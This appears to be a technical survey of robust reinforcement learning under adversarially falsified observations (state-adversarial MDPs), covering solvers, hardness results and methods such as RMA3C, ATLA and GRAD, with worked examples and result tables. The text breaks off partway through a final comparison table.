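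The three-state process gives a sound proof that an equilibrium valid from every state need not exist. With a single agent, such an equilibrium would make the agent's policy state-robust optimal, and this process has no state-robust optimal policy. Adding a second agent whose actions have no effect extends the proof to two agents.

*Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) summarises a 2023 proof by He and colleagues that an equilibrium exists under certain other assumptions. According to Han and colleagues, the adversary's policy must be a one-to-one mapping, so that no two true states produce the same report.

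Han and colleagues consider only memoryless policies to keep the computation manageable, and suggest that memory may not help. They point out that in the original matching game, an adversary can make the reports so uninformative that the agents still have only an even chance of guessing the state. If the agents are equally likely to start in M or D, memory indeed adds nothing, because no policy can average more than 50. But if they know that they start in M, they can match once and then choose different actions forever. This earns 100, while the best memoryless policy earns about 50.

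### Training with RMA3C

Han and colleagues built an algorithm, Robust Multi-Agent Adversarial Actor-Critic (RMA3C), to look for maximin policies in larger problems. Each agent has a neural network that chooses actions, and each adversary has one that chooses false reports. Another network, the critic, estimates the return from the true state and the actions of all the agents. The agents need the critic only during training, so afterwards each can act on the reports it receives.

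An episode begins with a state drawn from the starting distribution b. At each step the adversaries alter the reports, the agents act, and the algorithm stores the result and uses stored results to improve the critic. It then updates the agents' networks by gradient ascent to raise the estimated return, and the adversaries' networks by gradient descent to lower it. The adversaries' learning rate is a tenth of the agents'.

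The team tested RMA3C on four small simulated tasks in two dimensions. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In exchange target, each of two agents knows only the other's destination. In keep-away, an opponent tries to push an agent away from a landmark. In physical deception, two agents try to keep an opponent from learning which landmark is the real target.

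The comparison used three existing methods. MADDPG and MAPPO have no protection against false observations. M3DDPG prepares each agent for hostile behaviour by the others, but not for false observations. The table gives the mean reward per episode (higher is better) when adversaries trained by RMA3C altered the observations.

| Task | MADDPG | M3DDPG | MAPPO | RMA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −537.6 | −515.9 | −572.4 | −400.8 |
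| Exchange target | −71.7 | −70.7 | −109.3 | −50.2 |
| Keep-away | −14.7 | −13.5 | not tested | −9.6 |
| Physical deception | −0.95 | −0.70 | not tested | 1.23 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54 per cent is for RMA3C over MAPPO in exchange target. Over the best of the three other methods, the improvement is about 29 per cent in that task and about 22 per cent in cooperative navigation. Under random noise, RMA3C scored −390.2 in cooperative navigation, close to the other methods' scores with true observations. Its advantage nearly disappeared with six agents in the same task, where RMA3C scored −3,079 and MAPPO −3,122, a difference of 1.4 per cent.

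These scores are not worst-case values. The adversaries had learned to attack RMA3C's agents, so an adversary trained against MAPPO might have hurt MAPPO more. RMA3C's score could also fall against a new adversary trained to attack its finished policy. The experiments support the claim that training with adversaries helps against those adversaries, but they don't show how close any policy came to the maximin value.

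The theory only partly covers the experiments. The existence theorem assumes finitely many states, whereas the simulated agents move through continuous space. Gradient descent and ascent may also fail to converge, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. In keep-away and physical deception, the participants don't all share one reward. If each adversary tries to harm a different agent, the adversaries may interfere with one another, and there may be no single joint attack that is worst for every agent. The averaged worst-case value would then have no clear definition.

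Later multi-agent work has mostly pursued stronger attacks and practical defences. *SAJA* (2025) lets the adversary alter the agents' actions as well as their observations. At each step, the adversary looks for the change that most reduces the critic's estimate, although a change that does less damage immediately might lead to more damage later. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains agents that share one policy to find paths when an attacker alters each agent's observations. Training uses attacks from a fixed, previously trained model and penalises the policy for reacting sharply to small changes in its observations. The method does not solve the maximin problem because the attacks don't adapt as the policy improves.

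## Computing near-optimal history-dependent policies

A best history-dependent policy exists for any starting distribution b, but searching for it one history at a time is rarely practical. If the agent has four actions and can receive one of three reports at each step, the number of histories grows twelvefold with every step and reaches about 62 billion after ten steps.

Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore work with beliefs instead of histories. They convert the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which one player sees everything and the other sees only signals and its own actions. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) had already presented the first version of a solver for such games, and *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and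 colleagues, 2020) added full proofs and a way to play the computed strategies.

The solver depends on the game being one-sided, meaning that only one player lacks information. If both did, each would have to reason about what the other believes, what the other thinks it believes, and so on. In a one-sided game, the informed player knows the true state and has seen every signal and action, so it can work out the other player's belief exactly. The solver can then use that belief in place of the whole history.

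### Two half-steps for each step

In the games that Horák and colleagues study, both players move simultaneously and the signal comes afterwards. In an SA-MDP, the adversary sends its report first, and the agent reads it before acting. To model an SA-MDP as one of these games, Kaplowitz and colleagues split each step into two half-steps, and only one player makes a decision in each. For every state s, they add a dummy state s̄, which means that the true state is s and the adversary has already sent its report.

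1. The game is in s. The adversary picks a report ŝ from B(s), while the agent has only a dummy action. The agent receives ŝ and no reward, and the game moves to s̄.
2. The game is in s̄. The agent picks an action a, while the adversary has only a dummy action. The agent earns R(s, a)/√γ, and the game moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The agent receives a fixed signal that tells it only that a new step has begun.

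Each half-step has a discount factor of √γ, so two of them together discount by γ. The reward arrives in the second half-step, which would discount it once too often, and dividing it by √γ corrects for this. Step t consists of half-steps 2t and 2t + 1, so its reward contributes

(√γ)²ᵗ⁺¹ × R(s, a)/√γ = γᵗ R(s, a),

exactly as in the SA-MDP.

In the three-state process with γ = 0.99 and true starting state S₁, the adversary reports S₂ in the first half-step and the agent earns nothing. The agent moves in the second half-step. This move earned 1 in the original process and now earns 1/√0.99, or about 1.00504. Discounting that reward once by √0.99, or about 0.99499, gives 1 again. If the agent then stays in S₂, its next reward is worth 1.00504 × 0.99499³ ≈ 0.99, the same as in the original process.

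Theorem 2.3 of Kaplowitz and colleagues states that the two games are strategically equivalent. Deleting the dummy moves from a policy in the new game gives exactly one policy in the SA-MDP, and reinserting them recovers the original policy. Corresponding pairs of policies have the same return, so an ε-equilibrium of one game, in which neither side can gain more than ε by deviating alone, is also an ε-equilibrium of the other.

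If the agent had different actions available in two states that it can't tell apart, the list of available actions would reveal something about the true state. The construction avoids this because the agent's options depend only on which half-step it is in, which it always knows. The perturbation sets enter the game as limits on the adversary's actions, which can depend on the true state because the adversary sees it.

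The new game has only twice as many states as the SA-MDP, so the conversion itself is cheap.

### A lower and an upper bound at every belief

W*(b) is the highest worst-case value for a starting distribution b. A belief is also a distribution over true states, so W* gives the value of the rest of the game at any belief the agent might reach.

W* satisfies a Bellman equation, with beliefs in place of states. The agent chooses action probabilities, the adversary chooses a reporting rule, and each combination of action and report leads to a new belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent thinks the three states are equally likely, and the adversary reports truthfully except that in S₃ it reports S₁ half the time. A report of S₁ then has probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and after it the agent should assign probability 2/3 to S₁ and 1/3 to S₃.

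W* cannot be stored in a table because there are infinitely many beliefs. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Horák and colleagues adapted, keeps a lower and an upper bound on W* and tightens them at the beliefs that matter for the value at the initial belief.

The lower bound on W* comes from the worst-case values of fixed policies, which can never exceed W*. Each policy's worst-case value is a linear function of the belief. In the three-state process, always staying guarantees 0, 100 and 100 from S₁, S₂ and S₃, while moving once and then staying guarantees 100, 99 and 0. At a belief that gives S₁ probability 1/2 and the other two states 1/4 each, the first policy guarantees 50 and the second 74.75, so W* is at least 74.75 there.

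The upper bound comes from a set of points, each pairing a belief with a number that W* cannot exceed there. Because W* is convex, these points also limit it at every mixture of their beliefs. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes the bound as the lower convex hull of the points, which is the largest convex function that lies on or below all of them.

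In the three-state process, no policy can earn more than 100 when the starting state is known, or more than 66.67 when the three starting states are equally likely. The belief (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is 3/4 of the equal-odds belief plus 1/4 of certainty in S₁, so its upper bound is 3/4 × 66.67 + 1/4 × 100 = 75. The value at this belief therefore lies between 74.75, the lower bound from two policies, and 75, the upper bound from four points.

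The solver starts with much cruder bounds. Its lower bound assumes the smallest reward at every half-step, and its upper bound assumes the largest. It also uses the fact that the values of W* at two beliefs differ by at most δd, where d is the sum of the absolute differences between the beliefs and δ is half the difference between the two starting bounds.

### A linear program at each belief

To tighten the bounds at a belief, the solver works out a small game in which the players choose only their next moves and the current bound supplies the value of all later play. Each game is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, so standard software can solve it.

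In the half-step where the adversary reports, Kaplowitz and colleagues' program for the lower bound reduces to

maximise Σₛ b(s) Vₛ, subject to Vₛ ≤ √γ α_ŝ(s̄) for every state s and every report ŝ in B(s).

Here α_ŝ is the linear function the agent continues with after the report ŝ. The agent can choose any mixture of the functions the solver has stored, and α_ŝ(s̄) is the value this mixture guarantees if the true state is s. The constraints cap Vₛ at the value under the most damaging report that B(s) allows. A report that several states can produce appears in the constraints for each of them, and the agent must choose the same continuation for all of them.

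In the half-step where the agent acts, the adversary has no choice to make, so each Vₛ is simply an average over the agent's actions:

Vₛ = Σₐ π(a) [ R(s, a)/√γ + √γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) αₐ(s′) ].

The program chooses the action probabilities π(a) and the continuations αₐ that make the average of Vₛ over the belief as large as possible.

The resulting values of Vₛ, one for each state, form a new linear function, which the solver adds to the lower bound. This function is valid at every belief, not only the one where the solver found it, because it gives values that an actual policy guarantees. A second program, which uses the upper bound for the continuation, gives a new point for the upper bound.

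### Choosing beliefs and knowing when to stop

The solver tightens its bounds by exploring repeatedly from the starting distribution, each time following one path through possible later beliefs. At each belief on the path, it solves the small game with each bound and updates both bounds. To choose which action and signal to follow, it takes the agent's action probabilities from the upper-bound game and the adversary's reporting rule from the lower-bound game, so each player acts on the estimate more favourable to itself. It then multiplies the probability of each action-signal pair by the excess gap at the belief that pair leads to, and follows the pair with the largest product.

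The excess gap is the distance between the two bounds minus a tolerance. At the start the tolerance is ε. It grows along the path, because discounting makes a distant error matter less:

ρ(0) = ε and ρ(n + 1) = (ρ(n) − 2δD)/√γ,

where n counts half-steps and D, the neighbourhood parameter, is a small positive number. An exploration ends when no next belief has a positive excess gap. The solver then updates the bounds once more at each belief on the way back. It stops altogether when the bounds at the starting distribution are within ε of each other.

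Theorem 2.5 guarantees that this happens after finitely many explorations, provided D is small enough. Subtracting 2δD makes the tolerance slightly stricter than necessary at the belief where an exploration ends. Every belief within distance D of that one therefore also meets the tolerance for that depth, so a later exploration ending at the same depth must end at a belief more than D away. Only finitely many beliefs can be that far apart from one another. The depth is also finite, because the tolerance eventually exceeds the largest possible gap between the bounds.

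The last part works only if the tolerance grows from the start, which requires

D < (1 − √γ)² ε / (largest reward − smallest reward),

with rewards measured in the converted game. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and a reward range of 1, the first factor is about 0.00501² = 2.51 × 10⁻⁵, so D must be below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. For γ = 0.999 the limit is a hundred times smaller.

With only two possible states, about eight million beliefs can lie that far apart, and the proof allows an exploration to end at each of them at every depth. With more states, there are far more such beliefs. The theorem therefore guarantees that the solver stops but gives no useful estimate of when. In practice, Kaplowitz and colleagues needed an average of 2,564 explorations for random problems of eight steps with nearly 200,000 states.

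The comparison is also limited because every experiment they report ends after a fixed number of steps. The solver requires an infinite-horizon process with γ below 1, so they add final states with zero reward and set γ close to 1. They don't report a run on a process that loops, like the three-state one. In the three-state process, the tolerance grows by only about 0.5% per half-step at γ = 0.99. With bounds as crude as the initial ones, it would take nearly 1,000 steps to grow as large as the gap.

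### Playing the policy without knowing the adversary

The solver can update beliefs because it computes both the agent's policy and the adversary's reporting rule, but a deployed agent has no access to the rule its real adversary follows.

Horák and colleagues' construction avoids the problem by having the agent track a linear function from the lower bound instead of a belief. Each function comes with action probabilities and, for every action and signal that could follow, a continuation, which is another function or a mixture of functions. The agent starts with the function that is highest at b. It draws an action, receives the next signal, switches to the continuation for that action and signal, and repeats.

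In the three-state process, for example, the function for "move once, then stay" has "move" as its action, and after any signal the agent continues with the function for always staying.

Each function gives a separate guarantee for each true state, which holds against any allowed reports. The agent therefore earns, on average, at least the lower bound at b, whatever the adversary does. This bound is at most ε below the best possible worst-case value. Horák and colleagues point out that such a guarantee also holds against attackers who know less than the fully informed one in the model.

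The adversary has an easier task because it sees the true state and knows its own reporting rule. It can compute the agent's belief by Bayes' rule and use the report probabilities from the upper-bound game at that belief. This keeps the agent's value at or below the upper bound. Since the two bounds differ by at most ε, the two policies form an ε-equilibrium.

### Running times on random problems

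Kaplowitz and colleagues first tested their solver on a two-step game whose value they had calculated by hand to be 0. The midpoint of the solver's bounds was within about 10⁻⁸ of that value, well within the required tolerance of 0.01.

They then measured running times on random trees where the agent has four actions at every step and the adversary can report the true state or either of its two neighbours. The solver stopped when its bounds met a tolerance of 0.01. The figures up to depth 8 are averages over five random problems, and the last row is a single run on one core of a laptop.

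| Steps | States | Time (seconds) | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | under 0.01 | 6 |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 | 28 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 | 257 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 | 2,564 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 | 18,000 |

Kaplowitz and colleagues summarise the growth in running time as a factor of 20 to 30 for every two extra steps. In the table, the factor is about 18 between four and six steps, 35 between six and eight, and 42 between eight and ten, so it seems to be rising. Between eight and ten steps, the number of explorations grew sevenfold and the time for each grew sixfold. Running times also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 21 seconds at eight steps.

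Memory is a tighter limit than running time. The ten-step run used 8.6 GB at its peak. The number of states rises about sixteenfold for every two steps, so if memory grows in proportion, a twelve-step problem of the same kind would need well over 100 GB. It would also take about a day to solve.

The ten-step problem with 3.1 million states is not necessarily a great advance on Horák and colleagues' largest games, which had 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions, because the two kinds of problem are hard in different ways. In a tree, an agent that remembers its actions and reports can rule out nearly all the states. The 3.1 million states belong to 1.4 million information sets, which are groups of situations that the agent can't tell apart, so each linear program involves only a few states. The program takes advantage of this by splitting overlapping groups and solving many small problems instead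 of a few large ones. By contrast, the pursuit, patrolling and search games that Horák and colleagues solved can go on indefinitely.

The paper is inconsistent about the discount factor in these runs. The appendix gives 0.99 for the scaling tests, but the main text gives 0.999 for the finite-horizon experiments. The difference has little effect on running times over so few steps, but it changes how much later rewards count. A reward ten steps away loses almost 10 per cent of its weight at 0.99 and only 1 per cent at 0.999.

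### The Freeway test

The most realistic test used the Atari game Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Kaplowitz and colleagues let the agent make twelve decisions, and the game repeated each chosen action for 30 frames. They listed every situation the agent could reach and merged those that behaved identically. This left 5,242 information sets, compared with 87,375 for the eight-step random trees, and the solver finished in 2.07 seconds.

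The game began, with equal odds, at one of two screens, chosen because the adversary could pass off each as the other. The permitted distance between screens was 500, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences in pixel brightness. A change of that size could shift every pixel by about 2.7 grey levels on a scale of 256, or turn at most three pixels from black to white.

| Setting | Value to the agent |
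|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Adversary, both sides with memory | 0.817 |
| Adversary, both sides memoryless (approximate) | 0.759 |

The adversary reduces the agent's value by about 0.098 when neither side has memory and by 0.040 when both do, so memory recovers nearly 60 per cent of the loss. Kaplowitz and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to detect manipulation over time. The solver's bounds place the agent's value under attack between 0.81658 and 0.81686 when both sides have memory. The memoryless value has no such bounds, and an error in it would change the estimated benefit of memory.

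The comparison also gives memory to both the agent and the adversary, so it doesn't isolate how much the agent gains from its own memory. In the two-step game, giving both of them memory lowers the agent's value from 0.25 to 0, because the adversary uses its memory better than the agent does.

The test gives the adversary little uncertainty to exploit because Freeway is deterministic once the start is fixed. An agent that remembers its actions is unsure only about which of the two starts it received, whereas random events would keep creating new uncertainty. The twelve decisions cover 360 frames, or about six seconds of play, and an agent that can act only twice a second has few opportunities to respond to what it learns. The result shows that memory can matter on real game screens, but it comes from a single pair of starts.

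### How hard the problem is in general

A better solver might handle more steps, but no known method can avoid steep growth on every problem. An SA-MDP can be as hard as any partially observable problem even when the adversary has no choices. If each perturbation set contains a single state, B(s) = {o(s)}, the agent always receives o(s) in state s, and the problem is a POMDP with deterministic observations.

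McMahan, Wu and colleagues use this construction in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) to prove that defending against false observations is computationally hard. Deterministic observations don't make POMDPs computationally easier. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk note in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that any POMDP with random observations can be converted into one with deterministic observations that is only polynomially larger. The known hardness results for POMDPs therefore apply to SA-MDPs as well.

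| Policy class | Finding the best policy | Coming within a fixed percentage of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | NP-hard | no polynomial-time method unless P = NP |
| History-dependent, finitely many steps | PSPACE-hard | no polynomial-time method unless P = PSPACE |

P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that neither kind has a polynomial-time algorithm. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) gives the same classification for exact solutions. The results on approximation come from Lusena and colleagues, whose definition of a memoryless policy does not allow randomising.

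*My Brain is Full* (2013) reports that no algorithm can find an optimal policy for every POMDP without a final step. Theorem 2.5 is consistent with this because it guarantees only a value within ε of the optimum, and only for discounted rewards.

McMahan and colleagues state in their Proposition 5 that computing even a near-optimal defence is NP-hard, including when both sides must use Markovian policies. For randomised memoryless policies, which can be the best kind in an SA-MDP, they cite a result that covers only the exact optimum, so their proof does not establish how hard it is to compute a near-optimal policy in that class.

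The construction also relies on an adversary that may be unable to show the agent the true state, since {o(s)} need not contain s. In most applications the adversary can leave the observation unchanged, for example when it may shift a reading by anything up to a fixed amount. If B(s) must contain s, the only possible singleton is {s}, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, which is easy to solve.

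However, the problem remains hard with larger sets. Let B(s) contain every state that has the same observation as s in the POMDP. The agent can guarantee the best value achievable in the POMDP by treating all reports from one such group alike. The adversary can limit the agent to the information it would have in the POMDP by always reporting the same member of each group. The best worst-case value in the SA-MDP therefore equals the best value in the POMDP. A near-optimal policy for the SA-MDP also gives one for the POMDP, which responds to each observation as the SA-MDP policy responds to the chosen member of that group. This argument works for both memoryless and history-dependent policies. It also covers adversaries that can only shift a reading slightly, because one can give the states of each group nearly identical coordinates and keep the groups far apart.

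These results concern the worst cases in a large class of problems. Lusena and colleagues stress that a fast method may still do well on many problems in the class, though it can't be guaranteed to do well on all of them.

Other kinds of attack are much easier to defend against. McMahan and colleagues also consider attackers who change the agent's actions, its rewards or the true state itself. If the agent sees the state correctly and the attacker wants only to harm it, an optimal memoryless defence takes polynomial time to compute. When the attacker can change rewards, this result requires the number of possible rewards to be finite. For a process with a fixed number of steps, the same holds even if the attacker has aims of its own. The agent can then work backwards from the last step, predicting the attacker's best response to each action in each state. This method fails when observations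 are falsified, because the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

They illustrate both attack and defence on a ten-by-ten grid with pools of lava, where an attacker can interfere only in two corner regions. The ordinary optimal policy earns 3 without an attack and −100 when the attacker falsifies the agent's position in those regions. The computed defence still earns 3 and is safe from false observations, because it takes an equally short route that passes between the two regions. Few problems have a route that avoids the attacker without reducing the reward.

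Although finding a good policy is hard, McMahan and colleagues show that the best attack on a fixed policy can be computed in polynomial time if the policy's memory is finite and its size counts as part of the problem size. The adversary then faces an ordinary MDP whose states combine the true state with the contents of the agent's memory. "Move once, then stay" needs one bit of memory, to record whether the agent has moved. *My Brain is Full* reports that limiting the memory also reduces the search for the best policy from PSPACE-hard to NP-hard. A designer who settles for a small memory may miss the best history-dependent policy, but can still compute exactly what the chosen policy guarantees.

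## Learned policies with memory

The exact solver handles about ten time steps of a small problem. A simulated walking robot runs for hundreds of time steps, and its observations include continuous joint angles and speeds, so researchers train neural networks instead. A feed-forward network computes its action from the current report alone, which makes the policy memoryless. A recurrent network also carries numbers from each step to the next and updates them with every report, so its actions can depend on the history. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a common recurrent design that learns which information to keep and which to discard.

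### Alternating training with a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues proposed LSTM policies for SA-MDPs in 2021. They reasoned that a fixed, memoryless adversary turns the agent's problem into a POMDP, and that POMDPs usually require memory. They tested the idea on the small grid where false positions had led an agent into a trap. A POMDP solver given the adversary's reporting rule found a policy with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward.

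POMDP solvers can't handle a simulated robot, so for robots the team trained an LSTM by trial and error. An agent that trains against one fixed adversary may learn only that adversary's habits. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) therefore lets the adversary learn as well:

1. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the agent on the false reports and adjust its network to raise its return.
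2. Hold the agent fixed. Run the adversary on the true states and adjust its network to lower the agent's return. The adversary's network outputs a shift to the reading, and the program cuts back any shift that would take the report outside B(s).
3. Repeat.

The simulator draws each starting state from a distribution b, and training raises the average return. The target of ATLA's training is therefore a maximin policy for b, which is the agent's half of an equilibrium when both the agent and the adversary have memory. ATLA does not guarantee that training will find such a policy.

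In the three-state process, for example, the agent and the adversary can keep changing their policies in response to each other forever. An agent that trusts the reports moves on S₁ and stays on S₂ or S₃. The adversary's best response is to report S₂ in S₁, and S₁ in the other two states. The agent then does best by reversing its rule, staying on S₁ and moving on S₂ or S₃. The adversary responds by reporting S₁ truthfully and S₂ in the other two states, and the agent goes back to trusting the reports. Both of the agent's policies have a worst-case value of 0, whereas tossing a coin at every step guarantees 50.

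ATLA changes the networks in small steps, which may damp such a cycle. Zhang and colleagues report that training reliably converged in their experiments, but even if the agent's return against the current adversary is stable, a different adversary might do more damage.

### Recurrent and feed-forward agents compared

The 2021 experiments used four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The adversary could shift each coordinate of the robot's reading by at most 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah. The team attacked each agent in six ways, training up to 200 adversaries for the strongest kind of attack alone. The table gives each agent's mean return over 50 episodes under the attack that lowered its return the most.

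| Task | Feed-forward, ordinary training | LSTM, ordinary training | Feed-forward, ATLA | LSTM, ATLA | LSTM, ATLA and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

Memory had little effect without adversarial training. It raised the return by 148 to 359 in three tasks and lowered it by 226 in HalfCheetah. With adversarial training (ATLA), memory raised the return by 248 to 1,006. In every task, however, training a feed-forward agent with ATLA raised the return more than then adding memory did. In HalfCheetah, for example, ATLA added 2,830 and memory a further 315.

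Even the difference of 315 may be noise, because the returns of the two HalfCheetah agents varied so much between episodes that its standard error is about 360. Each figure also comes from a single agent, the one with median robustness among 21 that the team trained in the same way. Choosing the median avoids reporting a lucky run, but the table doesn't show how much the 21 agents differed.

The last column adds a penalty that discourages the policy from changing its action when the report shifts slightly. This smoothing added about 3,000 in Ant and 2,300 in HalfCheetah, far more than memory did. A feed-forward agent with smoothing and no adversarial training reached 2,511 in Ant and 3,028 in HalfCheetah, ahead of the LSTM with ATLA alone. The comparison has no feed-forward agent with both ATLA and smoothing, so it doesn't show how much memory contributed to the best results. The LSTMs had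 only a single layer of 64 units, and a larger recurrent network or a transformer might gain more.

### Tracking the states that remain possible

An LSTM has to learn what past reports imply about the true state. The agent in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) instead computes this explicitly, keeping a set M of all the true states that fit its history. Computing M requires knowledge of which transitions are possible and how far the adversary can shift a reading, but no assumption about which reports the adversary prefers.

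Suppose a car is on a long street and its receiver can be wrong by up to two blocks.

1. The receiver reports block 5, so the car is somewhere from block 3 to block 7.
2. The car drives one block forward, so it is now somewhere from block 4 to block 8.
3. The receiver reports block 8, which is possible only from block 6 to block 10. Only blocks 6, 7 and 8 fit both reports.

The true state stays in M whatever the adversary reports. A belief computed by Bayes' rule can rule out the true state if the reporting rule it assumes is wrong. But M gives unlikely states the same weight as likely ones.

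### Acting on the worst state in the set

To choose an action, the agent uses a function Q(m, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state m and following its policy afterwards. It picks the action whose lowest value over the set is highest:

a = argmaxₐ min over m in M of Q(m, a).

Suppose turning left is worth 10 at blocks 6 and 7 but −50 at block 8, where there is a wall, and driving on is worth 2 everywhere. The lowest values are −50 for turning and 2 for driving on, so the car drives on. If its history had ruled out block 8, it would have turned.

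Sun and Zheng present this as an approximate solution to a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game. The agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary then chooses the most damaging response. They define an exact solution using the classic definition of an optimum, so one may not exist.

Their approximate definition allows a shortfall Δ. If W*(s) is the highest worst-case value that any policy can achieve from s, it requires

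W(s; π) ≥ W*(s) − Δ for every state s.

Some Δ always satisfies this, but it may be large. In the three-state process, W*(s) is 100 for every starting state, but no single policy guarantees more than 66.7 from all three, so Δ must be at least 33.3.

Sun and Zheng leave open how to find a nearly optimal policy under this definition. They prove a limit on how far their method falls below the best value without an adversary, but only for a version that stores Q in a table and ignores the history. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 19,900 times a bound on the error from one round of updates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can fall more than 100 below that best value, so the limit is informative only when the error bound is below about 0.005.

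The updates to Q may also fail to converge. With a fixed policy, each update brings any two estimates of Q closer together, but here the policy changes with Q, so an update can move them further apart. In an example from the paper's appendix, two estimates differ by at most 10 before an update and by 11γ after it, which is larger when γ is above 10/11.

The rule is also deterministic, which can greatly reduce what the agent can guarantee. In the three-state process the adversary may report anything, so M always contains all three states, and once Q is fixed the agent repeats the same action forever. It can then guarantee no more than 33 from its worst start, compared with about 66.3 for a randomised policy with memory.

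### Testing the belief and the pessimism separately

Sun and Zheng tested the method on a ten-by-ten map with continuous positions. The agent gains 200 for reaching gold, and loses 50 for reaching a bomb and 1 for each step. The agent can't list every possible position, so a recurrent network supplies 30 guesses in place of M. The true position may not be among them, so the guarantee that M always contains the true state no longer holds.

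The next table gives average returns over ten episodes when an attacker could shift the position by up to 0.5, the length of one move.

| Agent | Return |
|---|---|
| No defence | −53 |
| Pessimism only | −71 |
| Belief from history only | 46 |
| Both | 176 |

Using the history here raised the return by about 99 without pessimism and by about 247 with it. Pessimism without history did not help, perhaps because the agent had to guard against every position near the reported one.

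The comparison was unfair to the "pessimism only" agent, though. Sun and Zheng took the policy they had trained with beliefs and, at test time, gave it random positions near the reported one. An agent trained under those conditions might have done better. Ten episodes is also a small sample for returns that vary this much, with a standard deviation of 134 for the agent that used only the belief.

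The method needs true observations during training. When Sun and Zheng trained the agent on falsified observations instead, its return in the same test fell from 176 to 56. They call the losses from such training small, which fits their results on the video game Freeway but not this result.

On Freeway and another Atari game, Pong, the agent uses a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to generate several possible true screens from the current image. It doesn't use earlier images, so these results don't show whether memory helps.

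### Linking one perturbation to the next

In the standard SA-MDP, a GPS error can jump from ten metres north to ten metres south in one step. Real disturbances often change more slowly. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of wind, which is likely to keep blowing in roughly the same direction. They add a second limit on the adversary. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, the adversary must satisfy both

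‖pₜ‖ ≤ L and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ C.

They usually set C to a fifth of L. If C is at least 2L, the second limit has no effect.

The link makes past reports more informative, but only to an agent with memory. The difference between two consecutive reported positions equals the car's actual movement plus the change in the error. With L at ten metres and no link, that change can be as large as 20 metres. With C at two metres, the car can measure its movement to within two metres. If it learns its true position, say by touching a kerb, it also knows the next error to within two metres.

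An agent can't detect a steady error by comparing two observations, because the error cancels out. The adversary can therefore shift the observations in one direction for a long time. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for a robot to keep its balance than shifts that alternate between left and right.

The link also means that the problem does not quite fit the SA-MDP definition. The set of reports the adversary may send now depends on its previous perturbation as well as on the true state, so B(s) alone no longer describes it.

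Every linked attack is also permitted without the link, so adding the link can't lower an agent's true worst-case value. Yet Liang and colleagues found that WocaR-PPO, an existing kind of robust agent, did worse against linked attacks than against attacks with a looser link. They suggest that a narrower search makes strong attacks easier to find. If so, the less restricted adversaries missed stronger attacks available to them, so testing with them made the agent look more robust than it was.

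### Training against a population

GRAD, a method by Liang and colleagues, also avoids the cycle in which each side responds only to the other's latest policy. It builds on policy space response oracles, an earlier method for large games, and keeps every policy either side has learned.

1. Play each agent policy against each adversary policy and record the average returns in a table.
2. Solve the table as a zero-sum game. The solution gives each policy a probability, such that neither side can gain by changing its own probabilities.
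3. Train a new agent policy against the mixture of adversaries, and a new adversary against the mixture of agents. Add both to the table and repeat.

For the cycle in the three-state process, the table contains two agent policies, one that trusts the reports and one that reverses them, and the adversary that defeats each. Each agent policy earns 0 against one adversary and 100 against the other. The solution is for each side to choose between its two policies with equal probability, which gives the agent an average of 50.

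This is an equilibrium only among the policies in the table. The agent draws one policy and keeps it for the whole episode, so an adversary with memory can tell from the first action which policy it faces. It can then send reports that defeat that policy at every later step. The agent's expected return falls from 50 to 0.5, which is the average reward from the first step. The next round of training could find this adversary and add it to the table, but only if the adversary's network has memory. GRAD meets this condition because both sides use LSTMs.

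An ε-equilibrium of the full game must hold even against policies that nobody has trained yet, so solving the table is not enough. Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an ε-equilibrium when the process has finitely many steps and the agent has finitely many actions, assuming that each newly trained policy comes within ε/4 of the best possible response. Training stops when the new policies no longer improve enough on the mixture. Until then, each round must add a deterministic policy that the table lacks, and since there are only finitely many of these, training must eventually stop.

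However, an agent with memory has 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, deterministic policies over just three steps of the three-state process. The robots in the experiments also have continuous actions, which the proof excludes, and no practical test can confirm that a trained network is within ε/4 of the best response. So although GRAD's target is a maximin policy for the simulator's starting distribution against linked attacks, there is no guarantee that its experiments reached it.

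### What the population results can show

In one test, Liang and colleagues limited how far each perturbation could differ from the average of the previous ten. They compared GRAD with a stronger version of ATLA and with WocaR-PPO, which trains on an estimate of the worst-case return rather than against a learned adversary.

| Task | ATLA | WocaR-PPO | GRAD |
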